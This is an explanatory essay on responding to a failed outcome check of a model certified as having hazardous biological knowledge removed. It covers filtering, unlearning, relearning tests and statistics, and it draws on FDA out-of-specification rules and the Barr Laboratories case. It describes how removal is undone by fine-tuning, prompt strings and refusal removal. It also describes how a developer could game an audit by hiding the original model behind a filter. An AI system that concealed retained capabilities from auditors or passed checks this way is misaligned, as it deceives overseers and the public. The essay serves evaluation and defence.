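# Responding to a failed outcome check on a model certified for hazardous-knowledge removal

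## What a removal certificate covers and what a spot-check tests

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from huge collections of text. Some of that text is relevant to making biological or chemical weapons, and a model that has learned it can pass it on to users. Hazardous-knowledge removal is the attempt to produce a model that lacks this knowledge but keeps its other abilities. A removal pipeline is the developer's whole documented procedure for doing this, from choosing the training data to the last test before release.

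Suppose an outside body inspects a pipeline and issues a certificate that the pipeline, or a model it produces, meets a stated standard. Some months later the same body spot-checks one certified model and finds the dangerous knowledge still there. The test may have gone wrong. If it did not, the fault may lie in this one model or in every model from the same pipeline, and the two cases call for different responses. Some responses also stop working once the public has copies of the model.

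### Filtering and unlearning

Hazardous knowledge is hard to define. In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity on Google DeepMind's models, points out that the information used to make a bioweapon can also be used to make an antidote or a vaccine. The risk is still a practical concern. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

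A developer can try to keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by filtering the data before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in unusual detail. A program searches every document for terms on a list of biology keywords. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, over 90% of the total, go straight into the training set. The rest go to a small text classifier, which scores how closely each one relates to biological threats, and the pipeline discards those above a threshold. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search had caught, about 8% of the documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing that training took. It still limited the models' knowledge of biological threats after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (further training on a narrow body of text) on some 300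 million tokens, or word fragments, of threat-related biology. Earlier safeguards had failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that most leading developers do some basic data filtering, but filtering can mean very different things. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for pornography and personal data and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work. A developer could therefore truthfully say that it filters its data without having done anything about weapons. Targeted filters can also fail, and hazardous passages turn up inside otherwise harmless documents. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite an attempt on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with public weights, that had no useful effect. They suspect that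 results depend heavily on implementation details.

The other method, unlearning, starts from a finished model. The developer alters the weights (the numbers set during training, which hold what the model has learned) until the model stops giving the unwanted answers, for instance by running training in reverse on the unwanted text or by scrambling the internal signals that such text triggers. Unlearning takes far less computation than retraining from scratch, but it is much weaker than it looks. According to Casper and colleagues, the best resistance that independent testers have confirmed is to several hundred steps of fine-tuning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports the finding that current methods mostly obscure knowledge rather than remove it.

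### Certificates for a pipeline, for a model and for an algorithm

A certificate for a model rests on a test of one particular set of weights, so it should lapse when somebody changes them, even in routine ways. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when engineers compress a model to 4-bit numbers, a common way of saving memory, and it addresses this warning to people who rely on unlearning for safety certification. A model certificate should therefore name the exact version that the tester examined and any other versions it covers.

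A certificate for a pipeline covers more models than a certificate for a single model, but it rests on less direct evidence. The certifier studies the filter, the training records and the release tests, and predicts that models made this way will meet the standard, including models that do not exist yet. An outcome check, which is a later test of a finished model, tests that prediction, so one bad result can matter for models that nobody has examined.

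Filtering seems the easier step to inspect, since it leaves a record of what went in. Kota makes a similar point about personal data in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*. A company can already guarantee and prove that it leaves a given record out of future training, whereas unlearning is not yet verifiable enough to rely on. Filtering hazardous knowledge is somewhat harder to verify than this comparison suggests, because a person's record is a known item, while nobody has a complete list of the documents that teach a dangerous subject.

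Machine-learning researchers also use the phrase "certified unlearning", and they mean something else by it: a mathematical guarantee about an algorithm. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, set it out as follows. Take a training set, and a part of it, the forget set, that the model should no longer reflect. Let U be the model after unlearning, and R a model that a reference procedure produces from the remaining data alone. Both are random, because training involves chance. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible outcomes,

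Pr[U ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same holds with U and R exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other, so an observer can hardly tell whether the model ever saw the forget set.

The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the documents on the list. If a filter missed a thousand other documents on the same subject, an algorithm could satisfy the definition and the model could still answer every dangerous question. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for reversing the effect of particular examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole concept or behaviour they represent. A removal certificate needs unlearning in this sense. The mathematical guarantee also describes an algorithm over many random runs, so testing one finished model cannot show whether it holds. Sarmasarkar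 and colleagues train and unlearn repeatedly, guess from each result which data the model had seen and then unlearned, and use the success rate to calculate a minimum value for ε. The minimums were very small for algorithms with proofs but often exceeded 50 for methods without them. An ε that large allows such lopsided odds that it amounts to no guarantee. Their experiments used a standard image collection and Shakespeare's text, so the conditions were very different from those of a commercial chatbot.

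Much of the literature on auditing removal is also about privacy. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models how a regulator might catch companies that ignore deletion requests. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) ask what evidence a provider can offer a user that the deletion happened.

As of late 2026, no regulator or auditor appears to certify the removal of hazardous knowledge from models. The European Union's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce biological risk, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that providers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document it, which makes results hard to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes rigorous outside audits of leading developers. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge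 the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, describe sometimes sizable gaps between what unlearning can do and what regulators might want from it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unlearning among the commitments that countries might eventually verify, puts it one to five years away and calls current techniques insufficient. The response to a failed check should therefore be designed before the first certificate is issued.

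### Testing beneath a refusal

A tester who asks a model for something dangerous will usually get a refusal, which is little evidence of what the weights contain. Refusal is a trained behavior, and anyone who holds the weights can train it away again. Casper and colleagues count thousands of public models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A check that counted refusals would pass a model that still has all of its hazardous knowledge.

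Testers use multiple-choice questions, usually from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Experts wrote its questions to be close to dangerous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Random guessing scores 25%. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite scored 71% on the chemistry part, which is in the usual range for leading models. A model can also score well above 25% without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part. They built a cleaner set by dropping the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

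In a stricter check, called a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the model before asking the questions. A model that merely hides knowledge should recover it quickly, while one that never had it must learn it from scratch. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a design in which the tester splits the supposedly forgotten facts into two parts, fine-tunes on one and asks about the other. The fine-tuning text does not contain the answers, so a jump in the score suggests that the knowledge was still in the weights.

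With enough data and training, any model can learn anything in the textbooks, so a relearning test is only informative if it has a fixed budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes used filtering to justify publishing weights. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at viral proteins and largely preserved their other abilities. Fine-tuning on the missing virus families then restored the lost performance, for about 80 dollars of computing even in the largest models. Those models would fail a relearning test with an 80-dollar budget but may well pass one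 with a much smaller budget. Protein models are smaller than chatbots, and the result assumes that the attacker can get the missing data, so the 80-dollar figure does not carry over to chatbots, but their test results also depend on the budget.

In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) took eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a public model from Meta, each treated with a different unlearning method. They gave every copy the same modest fine-tuning and measured how much accuracy it regained on hazardous biology and computer-security questions. Five copies regained between 6 and 30 percentage points. The other six regained about one point at most, but none of them had unlearned successfully. Three were so damaged that they could do little of anything, and three had barely changed under unlearning, so they had nothing to regain. A sensible check therefore scores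 a model's accuracy after fine-tuning, rather than the accuracy it regains, to identify models that never forgot, and adds a test of general ability to identify damaged ones.

Even a well-made relearning test doesn't measure what a model can do with information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer threat-related questions well when the prompt included a passage with the answer. A removal certificate covers what is in the weights, so it doesn't rule out a model getting the same information from a search engine.

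### Terms from the drug industry

Drug manufacturers have faced this kind of problem for decades. Each production run makes a batch, which must meet a specification that lists the required tests and their limits, such as the least active ingredient and the most impurity allowed. Good manufacturing practice is the set of rules for how a factory operates, including its records and laboratory. Process validation is the evidence, gathered before and after the drug goes on sale, that a process reliably produces batches within specification. Laboratories destroy the tablets they test, so confidence in the rest has to depend on the process, and a failing result casts doubt on the sample, the batch and the process together. Since at least the early 1990s, American regulators and courts have argued with manufacturers over what a laboratory may do after an out-of-specification result, meaning one outside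 the limits. The resulting rules are the best-developed model available, but it is unclear how well they fit language models, which testers can copy and test repeatedly without using them up.

### Twelve models and one failure

In a hypothetical case, a developer has made twelve models, M1 to M12, under a single pipeline certificate. It used version 1 of its data filter for M1 to M5 and version 2 for M6 to M12. The certifier has spot-checked four of the twelve models.

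| Data filter | Models | Passed | Failed | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | M1–M5 | M2, M4 | none | M1, M3, M5 |
| Version 2 | M6–M12 | M6 | M9 | M7, M8, M10, M11, M12 |

The check is a relearning test. The certifier fine-tunes a copy of the model within a fixed budget, then asks it 500 four-option questions, having already removed any that a model can guess from the options. The acceptance limit, set in advance, is 35%, or 175 correct answers. A model guessing at random would average 125 and would almost never reach 175.

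Sound models, those that really lack the hazardous knowledge, can still use ordinary biology to answer some questions, and fine-tuning runs vary, so the check wrongly fails 3% of them. It catches 80% of deficient models, so the passes of M2, M4 and M6 are good evidence, but not proof, that those models are sound. A real certifier would have to estimate both rates on models whose condition it already knew, such as the matched pairs with and without filtering that O'Brien and colleagues have published.

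M9 scored 41%, or 205 correct answers, 30 over the limit. Luck with the questions is an unlikely explanation, because a model whose true rate was exactly 35% would do that well about three times in a thousand. A fault in the fine-tuning or the scoring is still possible. M9 runs only on its developer's servers, so the developer can switch it off immediately. M11 came through the same version of the filter, and nobody has checked it. Its weights are public, so copies may already be on machines the developer cannot reach.

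## Suspect results and confirmed failures

M9's 41% came from one run of one test. Before the certifier can count it as a failure, someone has to find out whether the test went wrong. The drug industry's rules for investigating suspect test results are detailed enough to try on M9.

### One bad result and a failed batch

Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had repeatedly criticised the drug manufacturer Barr Laboratories before the government sought an injunction against it in 1992. The two sides disagreed about what counted as a failure. The government held that a batch failed whenever a single test result fell outside its limits. Barr treated the first bad result as a warning and counted the batch as failed only if further tests confirmed it.

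In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey did not fully accept either side's position. Judge Alfred Wolin called the government's rule extreme because it would condemn a whole batch over one bad tablet in a million tested. He also refused to let Barr answer a bad result with little more than a retest. The analyst and a supervisor first had to review the laboratory work step by step and record their findings. Firms had to complete every investigation within thirty business days.

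Wolin sorted the causes of out-of-specification results into three categories. The third column below gives a possible counterpart for each in a removal pipeline.

| Category | In a drug factory | In a removal pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory error | An analyst miscalculates or an instrument malfunctions | The tester loads the wrong file or a script misreads the answers |
| Operator error | A worker adds too little of the active ingredient | An engineer forgets to run one data source through the filter |
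| Process error | Everyone follows the instructions, but the prescribed mixing time is wrong | Everyone follows the instructions, but the keyword list misses relevant documents |

Only operator and process errors count as failures under this scheme, because a laboratory error does not affect the quality of the batch. Similar mistakes can fall into different categories. A certifier that downloads an outdated version of M9 by mistake has made a laboratory error, but a developer that puts the outdated version on its own servers has made an operator error, and its customers have been using a deficient model.

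Wolin's objection about the one bad tablet does not apply to models. A bad tablet may be an exception in its batch, but every copy of M9's weights is identical, so once the certifier has ruled out a fault in the test, the result holds for all of them. The government's strict rule would therefore suit models better than it suited tablets if tests for hazardous knowledge were as dependable as a chemical assay, which measures how much active ingredient a drug contains, but they are far less dependable.

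### The laboratory phase

The FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes the current American procedure. It only makes recommendations, but a binding regulation requires manufacturers to investigate every out-of-specification result. This applies even if they throw the batch away, because other batches may have the same fault.

The investigation starts in the laboratory. The analyst keeps the test solutions and informs a supervisor, who should have no preconceived idea of the cause. The supervisor discusses the method with the analyst, then checks the raw data, calculations, instruments, reference materials and the method's past performance, and records all of it. An analyst who spills a sample should document it immediately. It is bad practice to finish a test that the analyst already expects to discard just to see the result.

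For M9, the certifier would first check that it tested the right file. This takes minutes if the certificate records the checksum of the version it covers. A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. The certifier would then check the script that marked the answers and the log of the fine-tuning run.

Chemists using chromatography, a method for separating and measuring the parts of a mixture, may also inject a reference solution at intervals. If its reading shows that the system is malfunctioning, they discard the data from the suspect period. A similar check is worth adding to a relearning test, by putting two other models through the same procedure, one known to have the hazardous knowledge and one known to lack it. If the model that lacks it also scores around 41%, the test is at fault.

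The FDA wants laboratories to examine the original test preparations before discarding them, and some preparations do not keep. Computer files do, so the certifier has no excuse for losing evidence. It should preserve:

- M9's weights exactly as tested, and the fine-tuned copy that answered the questions;
- the fine-tuning text, in the order in which the model saw it;
- the random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, so that someone else can repeat it) and the software versions;
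- every answer the model gave, and how the script marked it.

If the test worked, the fine-tuned copy is a version of M9 with its hazardous knowledge made accessible, and it should be kept under tighter security than M9.

### How a removal test goes wrong

Some test errors are easy to recognise once somebody looks, but others are built into the test's design, so the certifier could follow its own instructions perfectly and still get a misleading score.

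The result of a multiple-choice test can depend on how the answers are marked. A tester can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the letters A to D, or let the model write an answer and check the text. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tried both on the WMDP biology questions with the same attack, which optimises a string of text placed before each question. The model scored 53.9% when marked by letter probabilities and 26.3%, barely better than guessing, when marked by written answers. With a limit of 35%, it would fail by the first method and pass by the second. Either method is acceptable, so the certifier has to choose one in advance, and a script that doesn't follow that choice is a laboratory error.

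Leaked questions can also inflate a score. The WMDP questions are public, and a model trained on them may have memorised the answers without knowing the subject. The certifier can search its own fine-tuning text for the questions, but only the developer can search the original training data. Keeping the test questions private would prevent most of this leakage.

It is harder to tell whether the fine-tuning revived old knowledge or taught the model something new. A relearning test depends on the fine-tuning text not giving away the answers, as *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) states explicitly. Feng and colleagues found that meeting this condition may not be enough. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on 100, 200 or 500 questions from TOFU, a dataset about 200 invented authors. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have known anything about these people. The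 fine-tuning should not have helped it answer the held-out questions, which concerned different people, but its accuracy on them still rose significantly. The team concluded that the dataset contains spurious patterns that carry over from one question to the next.

Attacks through the prompt have a similar problem. In an earlier study, a 100-token string raised an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues point out that the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions amount to about 1,430 bits of information, and that 100 tokens from that model's vocabulary can hold about 1,500. The string could in principle contain the answers. They propose that testers set an "injection budget", a cap on how much information a test may put into the model.

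But they also describe an experiment in which a model scored 64.4% on the biology questions before unlearning and 29.9% after. Fine-tuning it on just five examples, all from material it was supposed to keep, raised its score to 62.4%. Five examples are very unlikely to have taught the model that much biology.

The clean reference model helps separate the two explanations. If the same fine-tuning takes the clean model to 29% and M9 to 41%, most of the gap probably comes from something M9 already had. The comparison is fair only if the two models are similar in size and general ability, because a more capable model may learn more from the same text. Reference models may be hard to find for the largest systems, since few developers would train a second model just for this.

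### Luck with the questions and luck with the seeds

Even a test without errors gives a slightly different score each time, partly because of the choice of questions. If a model's true rate of correct answers is p, its score on n questions has a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of √(p(1−p)/n). For a model exactly at the 35% limit, this is 2.1 percentage points with 500 questions, so M9's 41% is about 2.8 standard errors above the limit. With only 100 questions, the standard error would be 4.8 points, M9 would be 1.3 standard errors above the limit, and a model exactly at the limit would score at least 41% about one time in eight.

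This calculation leaves out the variation between fine-tuning runs. Suppose repeating the whole relearning test with new seeds typically moves the score by 4 points. The combined standard error is then √(2.1² + 4²), or about 4.5 points, so even with 500 questions, M9 is back to 1.3 standard errors above the limit. More questions would hardly reduce this error. The certifier has to measure the variation between runs beforehand, by running the full test several times on its reference models.

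The 4 points are made up for illustration, but published evidence shows that random seeds can matter a great deal. *Representation Noising* (2024) presents a defence against harmful fine-tuning. Its appendix reports that the defence withstood three passes through the attack data with one seed but failed after one pass with another, at the same learning rate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned versions of two models and found that the random seed, the number of passes through the data and the randomness setting used when generating answers all affected the safety scores, often substantially.

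Settings differ between studies as well as within them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to compare their fine-tuning attacks with all earlier ones they knew of on models with more than a billion parameters. The comparison was rough at best because the models, data and settings varied, and one study that described its attacks as extensive did not report how many steps or examples it used. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* also notes that the field has no unified evaluation standard. A certifier therefore can't take its error rates from the literature.

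All of this is variation in the test. There is also variation in the making of models, and it is easy to confuse the two. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, measured both the variation that comes from training and the variation that comes from unlearning. They trained image classifiers from 75 different seeds per setting and unlearned each one ten times. If I is the number of trained models and J the number of unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average result is

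(1/I) × (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J),

where σ²_train is the variance due to the training seed and σ²_unlearn the variance due to the unlearning seed. Raising J shrinks only the second term, so repeating the unlearning on one trained model can't show how the method would do on another. For most methods the training term was the larger one. One method always gave the same result from the same starting model, yet across training seeds its accuracy on the supposedly forgotten images had an average variance of 455, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Lanyon and colleagues found the same problem in smaller experiments on language models.

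*SUPREME* (2026), another study of image models, reports a similar spread. For one method, accuracy on the images to be forgotten averaged 48.9 points lower than in a model retrained without them, with a standard deviation of 34 points over ten seeds. The order of the training data may matter too. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports unlearning runs on versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on the same data in different orders. Across four seeds, the results were close at first and spread apart as unlearning continued.

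The distinction also applies to large chatbots, although the numbers don't transfer because most of these experiments used image classifiers. If M9 failed because its training run happened to leave more knowledge behind than M6's did, the test was right and M9 is deficient. Chance variation in training doesn't excuse the failure, just as chance variation in manufacturing wouldn't excuse a bad batch of tablets. M6's pass and M9's failure could also both be correct, even though the two models went through the same version of the filter.

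### Three endings

If the laboratory phase finds no error, the manufacturer opens a full-scale investigation. Its quality unit, the department that approves or rejects batches, reviews the production records, looks for steps that might have caused the result and checks whether the problem has occurred before. The manufacturer may run further tests, up to a number of repeats set in advance. For M9, the records would include the filter's logs, the list of data sources, the unlearning steps and the release tests. If a batch of an approved drug is already on sale, the manufacturer must alert the FDA within three working days, unless it has shown by then that the result is invalid. M9 already has users, so its certifier would need a similar deadline for telling the people who rely on the certificate.

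The FDA lets manufacturers' own quality units judge suspect results. It can do this because it inspects the manufacturers. Nobody has comparable powers to inspect AI developers' removal pipelines, so M9's developer should supply the production records and may suggest explanations, but the certifier should evaluate them.

The first possible outcome is that the certifier invalidates the result. The FDA lets drug makers do this only if someone has observed and documented a test event that could reasonably have caused the result. In the Barr case, Barr documented the suspected analyst errors for a batch of propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug, then repeated the tests with the correct standards and got passing results. The New Jersey court let the batch stay on the market. For a batch of the antibiotic erythromycin stearate, Barr had only a statistical argument that analyst error must have caused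 the bad results, and the court ordered a recall. A developer who argues that the 41% result must be a fluke because the pipeline is so good is making the same kind of argument as Barr did for erythromycin. The FDA also expects laboratory errors to be relatively rare, so a certifier that keeps invalidating failures has a problem in its own laboratory.

In the second ending, the investigation traces the result to something that affected the batch. This confirms the failure, so the manufacturer must reject the batch, and the investigation extends to other batches that may have the same fault.

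Third, the investigation may be inconclusive. The FDA gives an example in which the limits are 90 to 110% of the labelled strength and the first result is 89.5%. Seven retests give results between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, and the production records, the process history and the other tests on the batch all look normal. The quality unit might then release the batch, but it should give the failing result full consideration and err on the side of caution.

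There is a case for even more leniency with models. The FDA's guidance is for chemical tests and does not cover biological assays, which are inherently much more variable. A relearning test looks more like a biological assay, and the one used on M9 fails 3% of sound models, so unexplained failures will occur occasionally.

A relearning test is more likely to underestimate a model's knowledge than to overestimate it, whereas a chemical assay can easily err in either direction. A poorly chosen fine-tuning run can easily fail to bring out knowledge that is there. Only a few kinds of accident, such as leaked questions or fine-tuning text that teaches the answers, can make a model look as if it has knowledge that it lacks, and these usually leave traces in the files. The defence in *Representation Noising* that held with one seed and failed with another counts as broken, because an attacker can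 try as many seeds as they like. If a thorough search finds no test error and the score is well over the limit, the certifier should treat the model as deficient even if nobody has found the cause. This does not apply to a score only a point or so over the limit, which luck with the questions could explain.

Suppose M9's checksum matches, the marking script works, the clean reference model scored well below the limit, and nobody can point to an event that would invalidate the 41% result. That result stays on the record, and the full-scale investigation begins.

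### Failing a test that nobody had invented yet

Suppose M2, which passed its check, fails a better test that researchers publish two years later. The developer did everything the certificate asked for, and the certifier made no mistake. Does this count as a failure?

New tests appear regularly. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the internal signals of unlearned models to tell whether a passage belonged to the material the model was supposed to forget. The probe worked for all the major unlearning methods they tried, even where the usual measures of the model's output suggested success. Models that retained more of this information also tended to be more vulnerable to known attacks. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete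 standard for open-weight models, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate prompts or the model's internal signals with far fewer resources.

A probe that detects a forgotten passage shows that the model retains some trace of it, but not that the model can explain its contents. A model that fails only this kind of test deserves a closer look, but the certifier would need to see it answer questions about the material before calling it deficient. An attack that needs fewer resources and gets the model to answer correctly is direct evidence that the model is deficient.

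The Barr case includes a precedent for the lenient view. The government wanted a recall of a batch of spironolactone, a blood-pressure drug, that had failed a test of how readily its tablets dissolve. At the hearing, the government conceded that the test became compulsory only in 1990, and Barr had made the batch in 1989. The New Jersey court ordered no recall.

That was reasonable for tablets, because the old batch would expire within a few years and every new one would have to pass the new test. But model weights don't expire. M11's public weights will work as well in 2036 as they do today, and attacks on them will probably have improved. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could replace a faulty update to its hosted model GPT-4o in 2025 by going back to an earlier version, but can't do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with over 3 million downloads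 a month. If certifiers copied the spironolactone ruling, the oldest models would face the weakest standard for as long as anyone used them.

Developers fairly object that if the leniency were dropped altogether, no certificate would ever be safe, because any certified model will fail a relearning test with a large enough budget. Running the new test on the clean reference model, which never had the knowledge, helps address this. If the reference model also fails, the test has shown only that models can learn. If the reference model passes and M2 fails, M2 had the knowledge all along and the old test missed it.

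Certifiers should judge blame separately from safety. M2's developer broke no rule, and a certifier should not punish it under a standard that did not exist at the time.

A fair new test has shown that M2 has dangerous knowledge, and the certifier should tell the people who rely on the model's certificate. It should also make clear that the developer met the standard that applied when M2 was certified. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting claims about such safeguards to well-defined and rigorously examined threats. A certificate written this way would name the attacks and budgets that the model withstood, so an attack not on that list would not make the claim false.

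The FDA also expects drug makers to consider whether a batch that is within its limits today will still be within them at its expiry date. M2's knowledge will not change, but the attacks on it will get better, so a certifier could leave some margin in the acceptance limit.

### Passing results

The FDA's procedure starts when a result falls outside the limits. Passing results get much less attention, although the FDA advises caution when an assay is low but within the limits. This imbalance is hard to defend for a removal check, because most of the faults described above can also produce a false pass. The tester may load the wrong file, the fine-tuning may stall, or the script may miss correct answers. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. A certifier that happened to choose a different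 format could pass a model that still had the knowledge.

Mild changes to a test have also undermined passing results. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) re-examined a published model that was meant to have forgotten the Harry Potter books. The gap between this model and the original shrank when the test used trivia questions instead. *Position* (2024) reports that small, harmless changes to popular benchmarks contradicted claims of successful unlearning, and warns that the benchmarks encourage developers to fit their methods to the test questions.

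A developer can deliberately build a system to pass an audit. Tiwary and colleagues trained models directly on the statistic that their audit measures, and three methods that had done badly on the audit improved by more than 0.30 on a scale with a maximum of 1. They then added a filter that lets the original model draft each answer and rejects drafts that the audit statistic flags. The filter suits their privacy purpose, but the original model still runs on the server with all its knowledge. If a developer did the same with hazardous knowledge, a certifier who tested only through the developer's interface might well pass the system. The certifier therefore needs the weights and a record of every component that helps produce the answers.

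If a laboratory looks for errors only after failures, it will miss the errors in passes, and its record will drift towards passes. The simplest remedy is to run the laboratory checks on every test before anyone sees the score. For models this takes little work, because software can compare checksums, confirm that the fine-tuning ran properly and compare the reference models' scores with the expected ones. The certifier can then reserve the full-scale investigation for failures and for passes close to the limit. M6's pass is the most urgent to re-examine, because it is the only evidence in favour of the filter version that also produced M9.

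## Retesting until a model passes

M9's developer will probably ask the certifier to run the relearning test again. The request is reasonable, because the test is noisy and one score is weak evidence for taking away a certificate. But the test passes one deficient model in five, so even a deficient M9 will eventually pass if the certifier keeps retesting it.

FDA inspectors found drug makers that repeated a test until it passed and then disregarded the earlier failures without a scientific reason. The agency calls this "testing into compliance", and many of its rules against the practice go back to the Barr case.

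### Barr's two-out-of-three rule

Barr made sixty drug products at plants in New Jersey and New York. In 1989, FDA inspectors criticised Barr for not investigating failures and not explaining its retests. In February 1992, inspectors listed 75 criticisms at one plant and 47 at the other, many of them repeats. Barr sued that April for relief from what it saw as ad hoc regulation, and in June the government asked for an injunction that would make Barr suspend, recall or change many of its products. Judge Wolin of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey heard both suits together that autumn. He issued his opinion, which likened the parties to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner", in February 1993.

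For years Barr had discarded a bad result whenever the retests came out well. By the time of the hearing, it followed a more careful procedure. After a bad chemical result, the laboratory looked for an error. If it found none, two more analysts tested the same sample. If both got results within the limits, Barr averaged all three results. It released the batch if the average was also within the limits. If the average was outside them, Barr took a new sample from the batch and tested that.

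Wolin thought the government's one-result rule was too strict, but he found Barr's procedure much too loose. He ruled that two good results out of three were not enough, and that the amount of retesting had to depend on the history of the product and the batch. Barr pointed out that other firms used the same procedure, but this did not persuade Wolin. Even Barr's statistician, Sanford Bolton, testified that two good retests can't justify discarding a bad result on the same sample.

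### What a firm may do after a bad result

A retest is another test on the sample that gave the bad result. Wolin allowed retesting only once an investigation was under way, and the amount depended on its findings. If an analyst made a mistake, a few retests can replace the bad result. If nobody can find a cause, the firm has to retest more extensively, and the bad result still counts. If production was at fault, the bad result is genuine and more testing "cannot infuse the product with quality".

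He also required firms to decide in advance when testing ends, and to reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory at that point. He did not set a number of retests, saying the number was a matter of scientific judgment. A footnote in his opinion cites testimony by the government's inspector, David Mulligan, that three passes out of four, or five out of six, could not overcome a failure but that "possibly 7 of 8" could.

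Resampling means taking a new sample from the batch. Barr did this when the first test and the retests had both given poor results. Wolin allowed it where the United States Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, provides for it, or where there is evidence that the first sample was unrepresentative. In one example at the hearing, an employee took the first fifty tablets off the machine when the instructions called for tablets from the beginning, middle and end of the run.

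Resampling makes little sense for M9, because every copy of the weights is the same model. The closest equivalent would be for the developer to retrain M9 slightly and ask the certifier to test the new version. But that version would be a different model, so a pass would be no evidence about the one customers have been using.

Wolin told firms that they should generally avoid averaging, because an average hides the differences between results. With limits of 90 to 110, results of 89, 89 and 92 average 90, which passes, although two of the three fail. He made an exception for microbiological assays, which measure a drug's effect on living organisms and give highly variable results. For those the Pharmacopeia prefers an average, and good practice is to include failing results in it.

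An outlier test is a statistical procedure that flags a result too far from the others to belong with them. Wolin allowed firms to use one to discount a bad result in a biological assay but not in a chemical one, because the Pharmacopeia mentioned outlier tests only for biological assays. BioPharm International's *A History of the OOS Problem* (2007) ridicules this reasoning, comparing it to banning geometry from the laboratory because the Pharmacopeia does not mention it. The criticism is fair, but the article also accepts that a drug firm should investigate the cause of an outlier, so its position is closer to Wolin's than it looks. The FDA now allows firms to use an outlier test on a chemical result only to show how far the result lies from the rest, not to invalidate it.

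### Fifteen batches

The government asked for a recall of fifteen batches, and Wolin ordered the recall of twelve. Barr had released eight of those twelve because a new sample passed, after both the first test and the retests of the original sample had failed.

| Batch | What went wrong | What Barr did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspirin with codeine | One of the first ten tablets had 64.8% of the labelled codeine, and the lowest permissible value was 75% | Tested fifty more, all within limits | Recall |
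| Hydrocodone with acetaminophen | A bad result in the potency assay | Retested twice, with passing results | Recall |
| Hydroxyzine pamoate | Bad results for both potency and uniformity | Investigated both, found that analysts had not followed the uniformity protocol, and retested | No recall |

Wolin applied the two-out-of-three rule directly in the hydrocodone ruling. He was not satisfied with what he called a 66% chance that the passing results were true.

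The hydroxyzine ruling is more lenient than Wolin's rules would suggest. Barr blamed the bad potency results on errors in weighing the capsules' contents, but its only support was a statistical argument. Wolin accepted that the two problems were unrelated accidents because Barr had investigated thoroughly and considered all the data. A statistical argument had not been enough for the erythromycin batch, so the quality of an investigation evidently mattered to him as well as the test results.

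Fifty good tablets could not make up for a bad one in the aspirin batch, because the batch had failed a test of content uniformity, which measures how much individual tablets differ from each other. A batch can easily contain both good and bad tablets, so finding more good ones does not show that the bad result was a mistake. Seven good assays might make up for a bad one, because an assay estimates the strength of a ground-up mixture of tablets, and several assays of the same mixture should agree.

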